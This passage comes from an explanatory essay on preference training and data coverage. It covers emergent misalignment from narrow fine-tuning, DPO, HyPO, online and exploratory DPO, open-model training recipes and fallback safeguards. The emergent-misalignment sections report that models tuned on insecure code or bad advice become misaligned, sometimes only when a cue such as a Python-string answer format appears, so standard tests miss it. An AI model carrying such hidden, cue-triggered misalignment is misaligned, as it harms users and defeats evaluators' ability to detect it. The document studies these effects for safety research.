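Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found a feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training on bad advice teaches the model to play a bad character, which it then plays when answering every other question too. Another explanation, which Kaczér and colleagues attribute to Soligo and colleagues, is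 that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the parameters than misalignment in only one subject.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which counts against the idea that tuning changes the model's whole character. The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best-performing layer of each model. The distance also did not predict the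 effect of adding random tokens to a prompt.

Risk grows with distance from the data when the data shows good behaviour, but here it shows bad behaviour, so the prompts most like it are the most dangerous and distant prompts are relatively safe. An engineer can't tell from distance alone which case applies.

Two other studies support the view that the details of the data and the prompt matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the models' internal activity before the narrow training to explain 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores between prompts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. Forty examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it and prevent it from coming back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths matched,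 the model could become misaligned again.

Models also differ widely in how much bad behaviour they pick up from training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training subject. They express each change as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models weren't consistently more or less susceptible.

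Qwen3.8's result may not mean it is safer. The training method adjusted only small added components, and in 48 of the model's 64 layers these didn't reach the part that passes information between tokens. Ministral lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may come from lost competence.

### Tests that miss the change

A model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models the standard questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

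| Share of insecure code | Model | Standard questions | Answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Both columns used the same questions and differed only in the format of the answer. When training on the insecure code was followed by training on 10,000 harmless conversations, some misalignment also remained on prompts with such cues. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

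Harmless data in the mixture therefore protects mainly the prompts that resemble it. If 1% of users asked for Python strings and 22.3% of those requests got misaligned answers, the overall rate of misaligned answers would be about 0.2%, and a test on 300 randomly chosen prompts would have a roughly even chance of finding none.

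## When can new data do what caution cannot?

A pessimistic method can nearly match the best policy its data covers, but it can't find a better one outside the data. Finding one requires trying actions with uncertain results, some of which will turn out badly.

In the earlier example with two treatments, A averaged 0.60 over 1,000 records and B had two perfect results. The margins of error were 0.04 for A and 0.96 for B, so nearly all the uncertainty about which was better came from B. Treating another 10,000 patients with A would cut A's margin to 0.01 and leave B's unchanged. Giving B to 98 more patients would cut B's margin to 0.14. If B then averaged 0.80 over its 100 records, its lower bound would be 0.66, above A's upper bound of 0.64, and the clinic could switch to B with some confidence.

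If B is worth only 0.40, the 98 patients lose about 20 points in total. But if B is worth 0.80, a clinic that never tries it loses 200 points over its next 1,000 patients. The trial patients also bear any harm that the score leaves out. If B damages the liver in 1 patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 98 suffers it. If the clinic checks patients' livers, it could then notice the damage before giving B to everyone.

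Trials are usually safer for language models, because a rater can reject a bad response before any user sees it.

### Fresh samples without new judgments

Song and colleagues, who proved that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF, also propose a hybrid of the two that uses fresh responses nobody has judged. Ideally, an engineer would discard every policy whose KL divergence from the reference model exceeds the most that RLHF allows, and then run DPO on the rest. Nobody can list all those policies, so hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses a penalty instead. Each training step works as follows:

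1. Calculate the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs.
2. Have the current model write new responses to a batch of prompts.
3. Use the log ratios of the new responses, log(π/π_ref), to estimate the KL divergence.
4. Adjust the model to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the divergence, where the engineer chooses λ.

In the earlier three-response example, DPO's loss allowed a policy that gave a tenth of its probability to a response found in no pair. Suppose the reference model produces that response once in a million tries. The response would appear in about one in ten fresh samples from the policy, each time with a log ratio of 11.5, and HyPO's penalty would push its probability down. This would happen even if the response were excellent, because HyPO gets no new information about quality.

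Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data. In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was almost unchanged with HyPO, at 8.09.

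HyPO's win rates on summaries were still lower than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. HyPO's policies also diverge too far from the reference model for the divergence to limit unmeasured harm. A policy allowed to diverge by 27 nats could always do something that the reference model does once in 500 billion tries.

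### How each round improves the next

In online DPO, the current model writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and the model trains on the results before writing more. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* explains why online DPO can need far fewer comparisons than training on a fixed dataset.

Suppose the best response has a reward 1 higher than all the others, and the reference model writes it 1% of the time. With β = 0.3, the best policy under a KL penalty writes it 22% of the time. In 1,000 pairs from the reference model, only about 20 compare this response with a different one, so the standard error of its estimated advantage is about 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, the updated model writes the response 5% of the time, and if it is 0.5 too high, 60% of the time. The next 1,000 pairs, sampled from the updated model,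 will contain about 100 such comparisons in the first case and 480 in the second. Getting even 100 from the reference model would take about 5,000 pairs.

A less lucky first round could break this pattern. If the estimate were two standard errors too low, the best response would look no better than the rest, and the updated model would write it no more often than before. The paper's proof therefore requires each batch to exceed a threshold that grows with the coverage coefficient.

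The proof covers one-visit problems where rewards are linear in known features. Let C be a feature-based coverage coefficient, R a limit on how far the target policy's parameters are from the reference model's, and ε the error allowed in the final parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is

offline: C/ε²
on-policy: the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε)

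If C is 1,000, R is 7 and ε is 0.1, the offline approach needs 100,000 comparisons and the on-policy approach needs about 5,000. Both need roughly C comparisons to start, because the first batch comes from the reference model. The proof assumes that the judge follows the true preferences. If it doesn't, the model converges to the judge's preferences instead.

In an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes through a fixed dataset raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 32.0% to 41.3%. From the same starting point, three rounds of online DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. On Reddit summaries, offline DPO stopped improving after about one pass, while online DPO kept improving for five rounds. But the online runs got new labels in every round, so in the summary experiment they had five times as many in total. Some of the gain may come from more labels rather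 than better coverage.

Repeated rounds can also weaken a limit on drift. REBEL, another on-policy method, penalizes distance from the previous round's model instead of the original reference model. In theory, each round then adds the full reward again, until the model writes only the highest-scoring response. In the experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for earlier rounds reached 44.1% and was still improving. Caps on density ratios also compound. If the cap lets each round make a response up to 11 times as likely as it was in the round before, three rounds can make it up to 1,331 times as likely.

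### Could better data help at all?

New judgments don't help much if the model never writes the responses that need judging. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this with a two-response example in which the reference model hardly ever writes the better response. With β = 0.01, online DPO has some fixed probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalized reward throughout over 130,000 comparisons. A dataset split evenly between the two responses would have a coverage coefficient of at most 2 for every policy.

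That best achievable coefficient is called coverability, a measure from Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. It is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any dataset could have. It also has a simpler form. For each state and action, let m(s,a) be the highest occupancy that any policy under consideration gives it. Then

coverability = Σ m(s,a).

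If a dataset has an all-policy coefficient of C, then m(s,a) ≤ C × d^D(s,a) for every pair, and adding these up gives Σ m ≤ C. So no dataset can do better than Σ m, and a dataset with shares proportional to m achieves it. (With several visits, the definition uses the visit where this sum is largest.)

For each of the clinic's four treatments, some policy always gives it, so coverability is 4. If the clinic considers only policies that give A to at least 90% of patients, coverability falls to 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The actual log has an infinite coefficient in both cases because no patient received D, so a better log would help a great deal. If coverability were huge, no dataset could give a useful guarantee for every policy based on raw density ratios, though shared features might still help.

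The 2022 paper proves that a learner can benefit from low coverability even without a description of the ideal dataset. Its algorithm, GOLF, is the optimistic counterpart of version-space pessimism. It keeps every value function that fits the data, follows the one that predicts the highest value, and adds the results to the data. If the set of functions is Bellman complete, the average shortfall over T runs is at most about H × √(coverability / T), where H is the number of visits, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the set. Irrelevant details in the state, such as the weather on the day of a visit, don't raise coverability.

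The paper also shows that covering one good policy, which is enough for pessimism, isn't enough for exploration. Suppose only one sequence of 20 yes-or-no treatment decisions cures a patient. A log of that sequence has a coefficient of 1 for the best policy, and a pessimistic learner could copy it. A learner without the log might have to try a million sequences to find it.

The method in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, XPO, adds a term to online DPO's loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model, which encourages the model to try others. Some pessimistic versions of DPO do roughly the opposite, adding a supervised term that raises the probability of recorded responses. XPO's guarantee depends on coverability and avoids the exponential growth in 1/β. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with significantly less preference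 data.

A model trained to explore is meant to move away from the reference model, which weakens the limit on unmeasured harm. Engineers could withhold the exploring model from users and train a more cautious model on its responses after they have been judged.

### What published recipes do

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their full training methods, but several teams behind open models do. These published methods combine fixed and new data in different ways.

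*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained with DPO on fixed preference pairs and then with reinforcement learning on fresh responses. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for general chat, probably has about 260,000 pairs, because *GAW-PO* (2026) used 209,000 of them and reported that this was 80% of the set. Its reinforcement learning stage has about 172,000 prompts. Programs check the answers to mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts, and a judge model scores responses to the chat prompts, which make up 29% of the total.

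In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained their 8-billion-parameter model on rewards that programs can check, then with online DPO on about 243,000 prompts, using no fixed preference pairs. For the 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO alone led to short, brittle responses, so they first trained it on 246,000 fixed pairs, and the combination worked better.

Other teams skip DPO on fixed pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training on fresh responses scored by an existing open reward model, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only rewards that programs can check. According to *PaperGym* (2026), such verifiable rewards have become the dominant way to train models for reasoning.

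Verifiable rewards remove much of the problem of sparse data. A program that runs code against tests can score an unusual solution as reliably as a familiar one, so its errors needn't grow as solutions become less like past examples. But it measures only what the tests cover, so code can pass every test and still contain a security flaw.

Judge models and reward models can also score any response, but they may be wrong about responses unlike those in their own training data. In Apertus's online stage, the current model wrote 8 or 12 responses to each prompt, and the responses that the judge scored highest and lowest became the preferred and rejected examples for training. This is best-of-N sampling with a learned score, so it tends to pick responses that the judge overrates. The judge scored only helpfulness at this stage. Xu and colleagues found that scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness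 and instruction following were highly correlated. Average results on safety tests improved by 4 to 5 points over the whole of preference training.

The recipes also differ in how they limit drift. Apertus keeps a KL penalty during online DPO, with β = 0.1. Olmo 3 drops the penalty during reinforcement learning, and Ettinger and colleagues report that dropping it allows larger changes without causing overoptimization or instability. Olmo 3 still uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. Clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so small changes can still add up over many updates.

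Both teams therefore also rely on tests. For Olmo 3's DPO stage, the developers tried different dataset sizes, because stopping early gave better results, and inspected candidate models by hand. Xu and colleagues tracked how often their models produced degenerate text. During preference training, the rate fell from 1.7% to 0.6% of outputs for the smaller model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the larger. Such checks can catch visible failures but miss harms that nobody tests for.

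### When new data is out of reach

Some teams can't collect new data. A trial may be too dangerous for patients, and a company may not be allowed to show private messages to raters. Fresh samples also take a lot of computing power. Generating responses took about five times as much computing power as training on them in reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter version.

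**Choosing which records to label.** A hospital may have thousands of records with no outcome score because scoring each one takes an expert's time. Suppose recorded doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg, the benefit is linear in the dose, and the hospital has time to score 200 records. If it picks them at random, the feature-based coefficient is 4 at doses of 0 and 10 mg. If it instead scores 100 records from each end, the coefficient there is 2, and the estimates at those two doses are as precise as they would be with 400 random records. This is a G-optimal design, which makes the largest uncertainty across the doses as small as possible. With d features, the largest coefficient under such a design is d, which is 2 here because the features are the baseline and the slope.

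The paper on coverage improvement extends this idea to preference pairs. Half the pairs in each round come from a design chosen before training and half from the current model, and two rounds are enough however poor the initial coverage. The method requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper's experiments don't include it. Such a design also depends on the assumed model being right. Records from the two ends alone can't show whether the line bends in the middle, so a few records from the middle are worth scoring too.

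**Adding known bad examples.** Doctors know without a trial that some doses are fatal, and an analyst can add invented records of those doses to the data. But these records can distort the estimates for ordinary doses. Suppose half the patients got nothing, with a benefit of 0, and half got 10 mg, with a benefit of 0.2. If the analyst adds records of a fatal 100 mg dose with a score of −1, and these make up 1% of the data, the best-fitting straight line slopes downwards, so the drug looks worse than no treatment at every dose. To avoid this, the analyst needs a model that can fit a curve, or a separate rule that forbids high doses.

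Invented records should also stay out of the data that defines the penalty for departing from past behaviour. Otherwise, the penalty is calculated as if doctors sometimes gave fatal doses. For a language model, an engineer can add pairs that rank refusing a dangerous request above complying with it. Many prompts in the earlier refusal experiment had no such pair.

Operators can restrict a system to the cases its data covers. A clinic whose records include only adults can refer children to a doctor, and a company can block topics missing from its tuning data. Simple rules, such as an age limit, are easier to check than a learned measure of how familiar a case is, but they protect only against gaps that somebody has thought of. They also depend on the data showing good behaviour, which it didn't in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

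**Falling back to the reference model.** Before releasing a response, an engineer can compare the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give it. If the ratio is at most 11, the user gets the response. Otherwise, the reference model writes a new one. For any response, the tuned model contributes at most 11 times the reference model's probability and the fallback adds at most that probability again, so the combined system is at most 12 times as likely as the reference model to give it. If 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses does harm, the combined system does harm at most 0.12% of the time, even if nobody has measured that harm.

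This guarantee is strong, but long responses can easily fail the test. A 200-token response passes only if its tokens are, on average, no more than about 1.2% more likely than under the reference model. A ratio of 11 is a log ratio of 2.4, while the log ratios of HyPO's summaries averaged at least 27. Most of those summaries would probably fail, so users would mostly get the untuned model's output.
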